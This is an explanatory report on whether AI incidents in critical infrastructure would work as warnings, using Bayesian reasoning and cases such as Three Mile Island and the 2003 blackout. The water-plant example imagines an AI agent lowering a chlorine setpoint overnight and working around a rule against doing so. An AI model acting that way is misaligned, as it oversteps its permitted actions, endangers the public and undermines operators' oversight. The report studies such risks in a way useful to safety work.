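# Would AI incidents in critical infrastructure serve as warnings that change risk assessments?

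## From an outage to a changed view of AI risk

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, finance and communications. Their operators have used predictive software for many years and are now adding more capable AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It compares a failed model at a bank, which might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility, which could leave homes without power or water.

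Most such failures would fall well short of catastrophe. The power comes back, or an operator catches a wrong chlorine dose before anyone drinks the water. The second case is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Many people who worry about larger dangers from AI expect incidents like these to serve as warning shots, which are limited harms or near misses that reveal a larger danger in time to act on it.

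Writers define "warning shot" differently. AI Impacts, a research group, records a definition under which only a global catastrophe counts, which would exclude a power cut. An essay in the newsletter The Option Space includes any event that makes extreme future risks salient, even the release of ChatGPT. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happened, a sceptic can call the same event a minor bug that engineers easily patched. That seems right, so it makes sense to start from the event and ask what would have to happen before it changed anyone's risk assessment, meaning a stated judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is.

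### Three kinds of AI involvement

Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and breakers, as distinct from office and business IT. A typical controller reads a sensor and adjusts a valve or motor to hold a setpoint, the target value for something like pressure or chlorine dose. Operational technology can include narrow machine-learning systems, which are models trained for one task, such as driving a car or forecasting electricity demand. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners in five other countries, describes where plants use such models. Some controllers run small predictive models that balance loads or detect anomalies, and models in higher-level systems predict when equipment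 will need maintenance. These models can drift, meaning they lose accuracy as conditions depart from their training data. If a drifting model controls equipment directly, it can push a physical process the wrong way even though nobody has given a bad instruction.

An AI agent, by contrast, uses a general-purpose model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools. The model may be a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. An engineer might ask an agent to clear a fault and leave it to decide whether to restart a server, edit a configuration file or change a setpoint. CISA and ASD's ACSC place agents and language models mostly in business networks, away from the controllers, and advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Distance from the controllers is only partial protection, because an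 agent without access to them can still interrupt a service by deleting a cloud server it depends on.

Attackers can also use AI. In August, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported on a wave of cyberattacks against utilities and AI's role in making them easier. In such attacks, the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants.

The US Department of Homeland Security sorted the risks somewhat differently in 2024. Its guidelines, as summarised in *Security snippets* by the law firm Hogan Lovells, list attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and mistakes in the design or use of AI. That list separates sabotage from honest error, whereas the division in this report follows the role the AI played. If an intruder fed false sensor readings to a model that controls pumps, Homeland Security would class the event as an attack on an AI system. In this report it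 would be a narrow-model event with two contributing causes, the intruder and the model. A contributing cause is any factor that helped bring about an event, alone or with others. Real events will often have mixed causes like this, and an investigator who looks for a single culprit may stop at the intruder and overlook the model's role.

AI's role in an incident matters because it determines what the incident is evidence about. When a pump-control model drifts, people using similar models on similar pumps should worry first. An agent's failure has wider implications because the same general-purpose model may be running in thousands of other places with access to other tools. An AI-assisted attack is evidence about what AI lets hostile people do and how weak the defences are. It provides little evidence about whether AI systems stay within the instructions of the people who deploy them, a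 concern that an agent's failure would bear on more directly.

### Whose assessment might change

An incident could change the risk assessments of at least five groups. Operators decide whether an agent may change settings or only recommend changes, although it can be unclear who in a company is responsible for that decision. In a workshop report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" passed among senior executives. Insurers decide what to cover and at what price. Regulators set conditions for a whole sector. AI developers decide what to release and with which safeguards, and they may see the same fault across many customers. Forecasters estimate the probability of wider harms, including an AI catastrophe.

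Insurers, operators and regulators already have a method, called precursor analysis, for learning from events that stopped short of disaster. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) describes its use in nuclear power to estimate how likely a near-accident was to become an accident. The method needs detailed records, and the five groups have very unequal access to them. An operator can read the plant's own logs, an insurer sees claims, and an outside forecaster may see only a news story. The same event can therefore greatly change the operator's view of the risk without changing the forecaster's.

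### Five steps from event to action

For an incident to work as a warning beyond the place where it happened, a chain of things has to go right:

1. Someone notices the event.
2. Investigators establish that an AI system was involved.
3. Someone who knows this discloses it.
4. People judge the event relevant to other AI systems.
5. Someone acts on that judgement.

*Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) drew on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites to build a seven-stage framework that would help a site find the weak stage in its own near-miss programme. The five steps here serve the same purpose. They need not happen in strict order (an operator may quietly disconnect an agent and tell nobody), but a missing step limits who can learn from the event.

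An AI agent told to save money at a water plant might lower the chlorine setpoint overnight. In the morning, an operator could notice the low reading and restore the setpoint. If the operator treats this as routine, it will probably go unreported. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. They cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

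If the operator does ask who changed the setpoint, the next step is attribution, which means establishing whether an AI system contributed to the event and, if so, which one. The best evidence would be the agent trace, the record of the agent's instructions, inputs, tool calls and outputs. If the agent works through an engineer's account, the plant's log will record the change as the engineer's. This is presumably why CISA and ASD's ACSC want each AI system to have an identity in the logs distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. Attribution is harder when the agent belongs to an outsider. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that different parties then hold different pieces of the evidence connecting the agent's behaviour to whoever runs it. For example, the plant might have the network traffic while another company has the instructions.

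Disclosure depends on people who may have reasons to keep quiet or to prefer another explanation, as the dispute over an outage at Amazon's cloud business showed. Even a willing operator may not know where to report. CSET found established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but no equivalent for AI, and it found uncertainty about what counts as an AI incident. Definitions conflict on whether harm must have occurred. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" events, which would include the low chlorine reading. That reading would not be a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act, which requires actual harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents and concluded that triggers that wait for confirmed harm systematically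 miss incidents.

The fourth step is interpreting the incident, and a near miss can be falsely reassuring. *Using near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions* (2013), a talk at a process-safety congress, drew attention to research in which people read near misses as marginal successes, lowered their estimate of the risk and behaved less cautiously. The water plant's managers might likewise conclude that human oversight works, because the operator caught the error. That is some evidence for their view, but it shows little about how often a tired operator would miss such an error and nothing about a plant with no one on duty at night.

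Action is uncertain even when the first four steps succeed. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that tests several imagined disasters against a list of criteria, predicts that an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure would mostly lead to more use of AI for defence. Its attribution criterion requires only that people perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was. That may be a sensible standard for predicting a political reaction, but it can't show whether a risk assessment has become more accurate, because a false alarm about AI could meet the criterion as easily as a true one.

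### How far an incident should move a risk assessment

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on attribution. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

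new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents in infrastructure are seriously unsafe. If they are, the chance of an AI-caused incident in any year is 60%, and if they are not, it is 20%. The example assumes for now that investigators always identify the cause correctly. An incident is three times as likely if agents are unsafe (60 ÷ 20), so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9 and the probability from 10% to 25%. A year without an incident has a 40% chance if agents are unsafe and an 80% chance if they are not, so it halves the odds to 1:18 and lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%.

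Now suppose attribution is unreliable in both directions. People blame something else for 80% of AI-caused incidents, and a year without a true AI label has a 10% chance of producing a false one. If agents are unsafe, the chance of a true label in a given year falls from 60% to 12%. False labels in the other 88% of years add 8.8 points, for a total of 20.8%. If agents are not unsafe, the same steps give 4% plus 9.6%, or 13.6%. The likelihood ratio of a labelled incident therefore drops from 3 to about 1.5. Such an incident raises the regulator's probability that agents are unsafe from 10% to only about 14.5%, and a year without one lowers it only to about 9%.

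Introducing the errors one at a time shows which does what:

| How well people identify the cause | Probability after a labelled incident | Probability after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 25% | about 5% |
| They miss 80% of AI-caused incidents | 25% | about 9% |
| They add false labels in 10% of years without a true one | about 20% | about 5% |
| They make both errors | about 14.5% | about 9% |

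When people miss most AI-caused incidents, the regulator should expect a quiet year whether or not agents are safe, so one is little evidence of safety. It takes about eight such years to give as much reassurance as a single quiet year would if every incident were correctly attributed. Wrongly blaming AI for incidents, as people did when they suspected it during the American outages of November 2026, makes alarms uninformative too, especially when correct attributions are rare. With both errors, only about a third of the incidents blamed on AI in this example would really involve it. Campaigning for people to suspect AI more readily would therefore be a poor remedy for missed incidents unless investigations also improved.

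Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, argued that a risk analysis based on accident precursors should measure the signal's quality by its rates of false positives and false negatives. Nobody has good estimates of either rate for AI incidents in infrastructure, so the figures of 80% and 10% above are only illustrations. The example also assumes that people miss the same share of incidents whether or not agents are unsafe. If the most dangerous agents were also the hardest to trace, a quiet year would be even less reassuring.

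People can disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks incidents are equally likely with safe and unsafe agents has a ratio of 1, and no count of incidents, however accurate, will change that person's mind, though the details of a single case might. An agent trace could show that the water plant's agent had misread a faulty sensor, or that it had seen a rule against lowering the chlorine dose and worked around it. Either finding would add one incident to the count, but the second would be much stronger evidence that other agents are unsafe.

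## Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another American nuclear plant, Davis-Besse, went through the opening stages of the same accident without harm. Engineers investigated and wrote down what had nearly gone wrong, but the operators at Three Mile Island never heard about it. Neither plant used AI, but the case is useful here because official inquiries later traced the warning almost memo by memo, which is rare for a near miss. The best known inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), is usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny.

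### A misleading water level

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) supplied the reactors at both plants. In this type of reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel at such high pressure that it stays liquid. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too far, and operators can shut a separate block valve if the relief valve sticks open. The reactors had no gauge for the water level around the fuel, so operators used the level in the pressurizer to judge whether the whole system had enough water.

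The water level in the pressurizer indicates how much water is in the system as long as the water elsewhere stays liquid. If the relief valve sticks open, steam escapes, the pressure falls and water in the hottest parts of the system begins to boil. The steam from this boiling pushes water into the pressurizer, so the level there rises while the system is losing water.

On 24 September 1977, an interruption in the feedwater at Davis-Besse, a new plant in Ohio, made the pressure rise in the reactor's cooling loop, because feedwater normally removes heat from the loop. The relief valve opened and stuck open. Emergency pumps automatically began injecting water. The operators saw the pressurizer level rising and cut back the injection. They had been trained to avoid "going solid", which means letting the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam a small change in volume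 can cause a damaging jump in pressure. After about 20 minutes they recognised that the relief valve was open and closed the block valve.

The operators' mistake was serious, but it did no damage at Davis-Besse because the leak lasted only 20 minutes and the reactor had been running at 9% of full power. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down because its fission products are still decaying, and at first this heat is about 6 or 7% of the power the reactor was running at. A reactor shut down from near full power would have had more than ten times as much heat to remove. The fuel at Davis-Besse was also new and had built up few fission products. The water therefore boiled away slowly, and the leak ended before the fuel was uncovered.

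### Where the warning stopped

Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer who had looked into the event, wrote to several managers on 1 November 1977 to ask whether the company should give its customers clearer guidance on emergency injection. A colleague in the department that dealt with customers replied that the operators had acted correctly, given the danger of going solid. Kelly took the problem to Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling. In February 1978 Dunn wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel possibly damaged. He proposed that once injection started, operators should leave it running until the coolant was safely below its boiling point.

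The customer-service side still worried that Dunn's rule might itself lead operators to fill the system completely with water. In August 1978 one of its managers, Donald Hallman, asked another B&W department about this. The question was reasonable, but nobody treated the answer as urgent, and the guidance had still not gone out when the accident happened, 13 months after Dunn warned the company.

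Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, identified the same danger by analyzing very small leaks in B&W reactors. He concluded that the pressurizer level could rise while pressure fell, so operators who trusted the level might stop injecting water too soon. The Kemeny Commission found that his analysis went to B&W, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the NRC's independent advisory committee, but none of them notified the utilities that ran the plants.

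Besides having Michelson's analysis, the NRC had investigated the Davis-Besse event, and one of its officials had pointed out in a January 1978 note that operators were likely to make this error. The note circulated among staff who reviewed reactor designs, while other staff handled the investigation. The NRC therefore had both a theory of the accident and a real example of it, but did not combine them in a warning to plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector with wider concerns about Davis-Besse, eventually took them directly to two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

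The five steps from event to action were only partly completed. People noticed the event and established its cause. The supplier and the regulator learned of it, and a few of their engineers judged it relevant to other reactors, but nobody with the power to act on that judgement did so. Disclosure did not reach the utilities running those reactors, so they could not judge the event's relevance for themselves.

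The failure at Davis-Besse was one of nine times that a relief valve stuck open at a B&W plant before Three Mile Island, and B&W had not told its customers. A utility that knew only of a failure at its own plant could easily treat it as a maintenance problem. But if each failure had a one-in-ten chance of damaging the core (an invented figure), nine failures would carry a 61% chance of at least one damaged core (1 − 0.9⁹). As the supplier, only B&W was well placed to know about all nine, and an AI developer whose model runs at many utilities would be in a similar position.

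### The same sequence at full power

The two events ran in parallel until the operators dealt with the open valve:

| | Davis-Besse, 24 September 1977 | Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 9% | 97% |
| Trigger | Interrupted feedwater | Interrupted feedwater |
| Relief valve | Opened and stuck | Opened and stuck |
| Pressurizer level | Rose as pressure fell | Rose as pressure fell |
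| Emergency injection | Started automatically; operators cut it back | Started automatically; operators cut it back |
| Block valve | Closed after about 20 minutes | Closed after more than two hours |
| Fuel | No damage | Severe damage |

At Three Mile Island, the main feedwater pumps stopped at about four in the morning. Within seconds the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to indicate that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve was little help because it did not explain that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone shut the block valve.

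The emergency pumps started about two minutes into the accident. The operators worried that the pressurizer would fill completely with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the control room, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some of the indicators they needed were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. An operator had complained about the control room after an earlier incident in April 1978, but the utility had changed nothing.

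Within about 100 minutes the operators had turned off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking because so much steam was passing through them. The water then fell below the top of the fuel. Shortly after six o'clock a supervisor who had just arrived suspected that the relief valve was leaking, and the crew stopped the leak by closing the block valve. But for long periods that day they still did not inject enough water to replace what had been lost.

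The plant's structures held almost all the radioactive material. According to the Kemeny Commission, 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling loop. The extent of the damage to the core took years to establish. The commission cited an NRC study's estimate that between zero and a few tons of fuel might have melted. When engineers examined the core in the 1980s, they found that about half of it had melted.

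Investigators could reconstruct the first hours in detail partly by luck. B&W had installed a data recorder to help start up the plant and had never removed it, though the NRC did not require one. Without it, the inquiries would have had to rely more heavily on a jammed printer, gauges that had run off their scales, and the memories of people who had misunderstood the event as it happened.

### How the inquiries divided the cause

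The Kemeny Commission found that if the operators had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. By that finding, their error was necessary for the damage, but it was not the only cause. A valve that closed properly would have prevented the accident, and the commission thought that heeding B&W's internal warning could have prevented it too. The label "operator error" correctly described one contributing cause but was a poor explanation of the accident, because it didn't explain why two crews at different plants had made the same mistake.

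The commission attributed the accident to a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures. It criticised the operators' decisions, but also found that their training had left them unprepared, that key procedures were inadequate and that the control room was not designed for managing an accident. The NRC's own special inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, went further in its January 1980 report, concluding that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management rather than hardware.

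Congress's auditors, the GAO, then compared eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980). Most attributed the accident to a combination of equipment faults, poor training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but, given how it licensed reactors, had mostly thought them unimportant. Its reviews concentrated on large breaks in the cooling pipes, which were dramatic but rare. A government-sponsored risk study had shown in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission concluded from that study's figures and the operating record of American reactors, by then more than 400 reactor-years, that an accident like this one should have been expected by 1979.

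That finding is relevant to Davis-Besse, where a small leak did no harm. A regulator who thought small leaks were unimportant would have taken the leak as confirmation, but someone who took the 1974 study seriously would have seen an early instance of the accident it described.

### What changed after the accident

The first change came within days of the Three Mile Island accident. In April 1979 the NRC sent owners of B&W reactors an account of the Davis-Besse event, told them to look for similar events at their own plants, and told them that operators should not rely on the pressurizer level alone. This was close to what Kelly and Dunn had wanted, and the NRC needed no new research to do it.

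After the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant. It keeps the evaluations confidential, which probably makes people more candid but means outsiders cannot check the results. INPO also set up a programme to identify significant events from plant reports and send the lessons to every operator. The industry's mutual insurer made membership a condition of cover, so a utility could not easily ignore INPO.

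The NRC set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data and appointed Michelson as its first director. In 1984 a new rule standardised the event reports that plants had to file and required a narrative of what happened, including any human errors. The agency also began a continuing programme of precursor analysis.

By 1977, plants had long been filing event reports, but the industry had no group whose main job was to read reports from all the plants, decide which ones mattered elsewhere and make sure other operators received them.

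Sharing experience did not guarantee that anyone would act on it, as Davis-Besse itself showed. By late 2001 inspectors had found cracks in reactor nozzles at every other American plant of similar design. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC's staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency shelved it after the plant's owner resisted. The plant ran until 16 February 2002. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had corroded a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. This time both the operator and the regulator had received the warning, but they put off the inspection to gain a few more weeks of operation.

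### Whether the near miss could have done this alone

Preventing the accident would have required much less than the reforms that followed it. One clear letter from B&W or the NRC, of the kind sent in April 1979, might have been enough. *TMI Lessons*, Devanney's critical account of the inquiries, says that the utility that owned Three Mile Island sought $4 billion from the NRC, arguing that the agency's silence about Davis-Besse had caused the loss. The NRC rejected the claim. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the utility could repair the plant, and more if it could not.

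Precursor analysis might have come without the Three Mile Island accident, though more slowly, because in 1978 a panel reviewing the 1974 risk study had already urged the NRC to analyse precursors as they occurred. It is much harder to imagine a near miss leading to INPO. The utilities would have had to pay for a new institution and open their plants to their competitors' staff because of an event that had damaged nothing. Nothing in the 18 months after Davis-Besse suggests that they were ready to do this. *Three Mile Island*, a history by J. Samuel Walker, calls the accident the most important single event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The accident destroyed a reactor, frightened the public and made every owner aware that a failure at somebody else's plant could threaten the whole industry, much as large blackouts have pushed electricity companies to adopt common rules.

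Even so, Davis-Besse mattered to the reforms. Without it, B&W and the NRC could have called the Three Mile Island accident unforeseeable, and the inquiries would have had a weaker case for new ways of sharing operating experience. The records of the near miss showed who had known about the problem and for how long.

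## Three warnings from the electricity grid

The North American electricity grid offers three more cases. No AI system made decisions in any of them. The first is a 2003 blackout that a software fault helped to cause. In the second, Texas power plants froze in 2011 and again, far more seriously, in 2021. In the third, dozens of data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same moment in 2024. Investigators explained all of these events within nine months, so ignorance of the causes can't be why the responses differed so much.

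The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) plays a part in all three warnings. The electricity industry founded it after a 1965 blackout to write common operating standards, and until 2007 most companies followed those standards voluntarily.

| | Blackout, 2003 | Texas freezes, 2011 and 2021 | Data centres, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Area of 50 million people affected | 2011: 3.2 million customers cut off; 2021: at least 246 deaths | Grid stayed stable |
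| Main finding | Overgrown trees, failed alarm software, weak oversight | Power plants and gas supplies unprotected against cold | Backup systems reacted alike to voltage dips |
| Time to an official account | 3 months (interim), 8 months (final) | 6 months; 9 months | 6 months |
| What became binding | Tree clearance in 2007; alarm monitoring in 2018 | Winter protection, but only after 2021 | A duty on grid companies to answer NERC's alerts |

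### The alarm failure in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across eight American states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some places had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

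The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, Ohio. Operators can't watch every reading from a power grid at once, so they depend on software that alerts them when a line disconnects or a measurement passes its limit. At 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working without any sign that it had, and the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

The cause was a race condition, a programming error that does harm only when two processes act at exactly the wrong time. Two processes in the alarm software shared data that only one should have been able to change at a time, but a coding mistake let both change it at once. When they did so that afternoon, they corrupted the data, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the window for such an error was a matter of milliseconds.

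New readings then piled up unprocessed. At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. The system automatically moved its work, including the stalled program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about the servers but did not tell the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, saw from its diagnostics that everything was running, and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff didn't ask the operators whether they were working.

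The operators did get warnings by telephone. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's screens showed no alarm for it, so the operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. Other callers got much the same response, and no operator told the computer staff that the alarms had failed until 15:42.

By then FirstEnergy had lost three major transmission lines because it had let trees grow into the space that should have been clear beneath them. Lines sag as they heat up, and these three touched trees and disconnected at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three were within their power ratings, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and shortly after 16:00 the failures began to spread too fast for anyone to intervene.

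Just before the first of those lines failed, the grid could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 pieces of equipment. This is why the alarm failure mattered so much. The operators had about an hour to act, but for most of it they didn't know they needed to. Even working alarms might not have been enough, because FirstEnergy had no effective way to cut demand quickly. NERC later ordered it to develop the ability to cut 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes.

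The regional coordinator, MISO, was another safeguard, meant to spot trouble that a single utility might miss. Its software normally estimated the state of the whole region every five minutes, but a MISO engineer had switched off the automatic runs to correct an error, then gone to lunch and forgotten to switch them back on.

### How investigators found the software fault

People first suspected sabotage. The Blaster worm had begun spreading across the internet three days before the blackout, and a message attributed to al-Qaeda claimed responsibility. A group of security specialists set up by the Task Force looked for evidence of an attack and found none. FirstEnergy's alarm software did not run on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it.

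Explaining why the alarms had failed took longer. The software was part of XA/21, a control-room system made by GE Energy. GE's engineers, with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, went through about a million lines of code. They fed alarm data into a copy of the system in a Florida laboratory, but could reproduce the crash only after adding delays to the program, which made the brief collision more likely. They identified the bug about eight weeks after the blackout.

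GE told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without the bug appearing. That record was still compatible with nearly one such failure a year across GE's customers. If a system runs for N hours without a failure, and failures arrive at a constant rate, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/N, which here is one failure per million hours. More than 100 utilities had bought XA/21, and 100 systems running all year would accumulate 876,000 hours. FirstEnergy's alarm program had also failed before, though not in the same way.

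After GE found the bug, it sent a patch to every XA/21 customer and offered to help install it, even to those without a current support contract. Babcock & Wilcox knew about stuck valves before Three Mile Island but did nothing comparable. The companies say they knew the cause in October 2003, but CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* described members of the Task Force as still unsure in November, and news reports did not identify the bug to the public until February 2004.

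Both companies objected to accounts that blamed them. FirstEnergy's president, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, insisted that events on "any one utility system" could not explain the outage. GE Energy (2004) disputed reports that its software was the cause, and pointed out that operators had access to accurate information. GE had a point, because the rest of the XA/21 system kept collecting valid readings, and an operator who knew that the alarms were dead could have searched the readings by hand. But alarm software exists because people can't be expected to do that all day, so its failure was a contributing cause.

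The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, its operators did not know what was happening that afternoon, it had not kept trees away from its power lines, and the regional coordinators gave it too little help. The bug contributed to the second group, but the Task Force did not name it there, listing instead FirstEnergy's lack of backup tools and of procedures for checking that its alarms worked. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, since any program may contain a bug and a utility should prepare for that. However, someone who later searched the list for software failures could easily miss one of the most important in the grid's history.

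The inquiry also had trouble putting events in order. Many recorders on the grid had unsynchronized clocks, so investigators had to line up thousands of entries by hand. Analysts of an earlier blackout in the western states had the same problem.

### What the 2003 reforms covered

The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for companies that broke them. NERC had found that its standards were violated seven times on the day of the blackout, but it had no power to punish anyone. The industry funded NERC, and NERC's members voted on the rules they would have to follow.

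Bills to change this were already before Congress, and the blackout gave their supporters a powerful argument, but passing a law still took two years. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created a body to write and enforce standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC won that role, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

Trees helped cause two large western blackouts in 1996, and investigators told utilities to pay more attention to tree clearance. The advice had little force while compliance was voluntary. From 2007, a utility that let trees grow into its major lines could face a fine.

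The follow-up on software was much more lenient. The Task Force had asked for annual independent tests of the systems that utilities use to monitor and control the grid. NERC replied that its ordinary audits would be enough. In the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006), the two governments accepted this, provided the audits explicitly covered those systems. They had also recommended that regulators require every XA/21 user to check with GE that the fault could not recur. They closed that item based on statements by company spokespeople in the press. GE had probably done what it said, but a press statement could not show how many of its customers had installed the patch.

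Some measures dealt with software more broadly. NERC made FirstEnergy apply GE's fixes, and the Task Force wanted staff trained to recognise when automated systems were misbehaving. But the inquiry produced more new rules about intrusion, which it had ruled out as a cause of the blackout, than about the software fault it had found. Of its 46 recommendations, 13 concerned security, and most of those were aimed at keeping out intruders. Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, defended this emphasis to The Register, saying that a failure like FirstEnergy's was extremely rare. He may have been right about the relative risks, since the investigators had found real security weaknesses at some companies.

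The Task Force had noted that an alarm system can be set up to warn operators when it stops working, and that FirstEnergy's was not. NERC made such a warning compulsory for grid operators in a standard that took effect in April 2018. The binding rule on trees had come within four years of the blackout, but this one took more than fourteen. One likely reason for the delay is that GE's patch seemed to have solved the problem. The patch fixed one bug in one product, but it didn't help operators whose alarm software, from any supplier, stopped for some other reason.

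### Texas froze twice

In Texas the cause was much easier to understand. Power plants contain water pipes and pressure sensors that can freeze, and operators can protect them with insulation, heaters and windbreaks. Operators in colder states do this routinely. Texas plants often stand in the open air to shed heat in summer, and many had little protection.

During a cold spell at the start of February 2011, 210 generating units on the main Texas grid broke down, lost output or failed to start. The grid's operator, ERCOT, had to cut 4,000 megawatts of demand by switching neighbourhoods off in turn. The cuts affected about 3.2 million customers and had ended by the afternoon of the day they began.

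In August 2011, FERC and NERC published a joint inquiry in which they found that inadequate protection against cold was a major cause. After a freeze in December 1989, the state's utility regulator had advised generators to winterise their plants but did not require it, and many of the generators that failed in 2011 had also failed in 1989.

The response in 2011 was again mostly advice. Texas passed a law that had the regulator review plants' emergency plans but set no minimum level of protection. NERC issued a voluntary guideline on preparing for winter. A plant owner who bought heaters would bear the whole cost, while most of the benefit in a rare freeze would go to everyone else on the grid. The short, orderly outages of 2011 may also have reassured people, because ERCOT's emergency plan had worked.

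The freeze of February 2021 was colder and lasted longer. Across Texas and neighbouring states, 1,045 generating units failed wholly or partly. ERCOT cut as much as 20,000 megawatts, five times the 2011 figure, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days. The state health department counted 246 deaths. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by comparing total deaths with the number expected for the time of year.

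The whole Texas grid might have collapsed, and restoring it could have taken weeks. The grid runs at 60 hertz, and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Early on 15 February, the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes at that level, more generators would have begun disconnecting to protect themselves, reducing supply further.

Before the power was back, Governor Greg Abbott went on national television and blamed wind and solar power. Some wind turbines had frozen, but an inquiry by FERC and NERC later found that well over half of the failed units burned natural gas. Frozen equipment caused the most failures, followed by fuel problems, which arose partly because gas wells had frozen and partly because the emergency power cuts had switched off equipment that supplied gas to the power plants. The inquiry also found that 81% of the freezing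 failures happened at temperatures the plants were supposed to withstand.

This time the rules were binding. In June 2021 Texas passed a law that required power plants to prepare for extreme weather and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. The regulator had its first winter rule in place by October. Rules for gas suppliers followed in 2022. Texas got through freezes in December 2022 and January 2024 without ordering blackouts, which is encouraging, though neither was as severe as the 2021 freeze.

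The process that led to binding federal standards began with a near miss, not with deaths. In January 2018, another cold spell nearly forced grid operators in the south-central states to order emergency power cuts. FERC and NERC investigated and in 2019 recommended a mandatory standard, so NERC was already drafting one when Texas froze in 2021. FERC approved it that August, and it took effect in April 2023. A stricter standard requiring physical protection against freezing followed in October 2024. The 2021 disaster probably made the resulting rules stronger and harder for the industry to resist.

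### Data centres that disconnected together

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line against lightning failed there and caused a short circuit. Equipment at each end of the line disconnected it, then tried three times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. The fault had not cleared, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted less than a tenth of a second and briefly lowered the voltage in the surrounding area.

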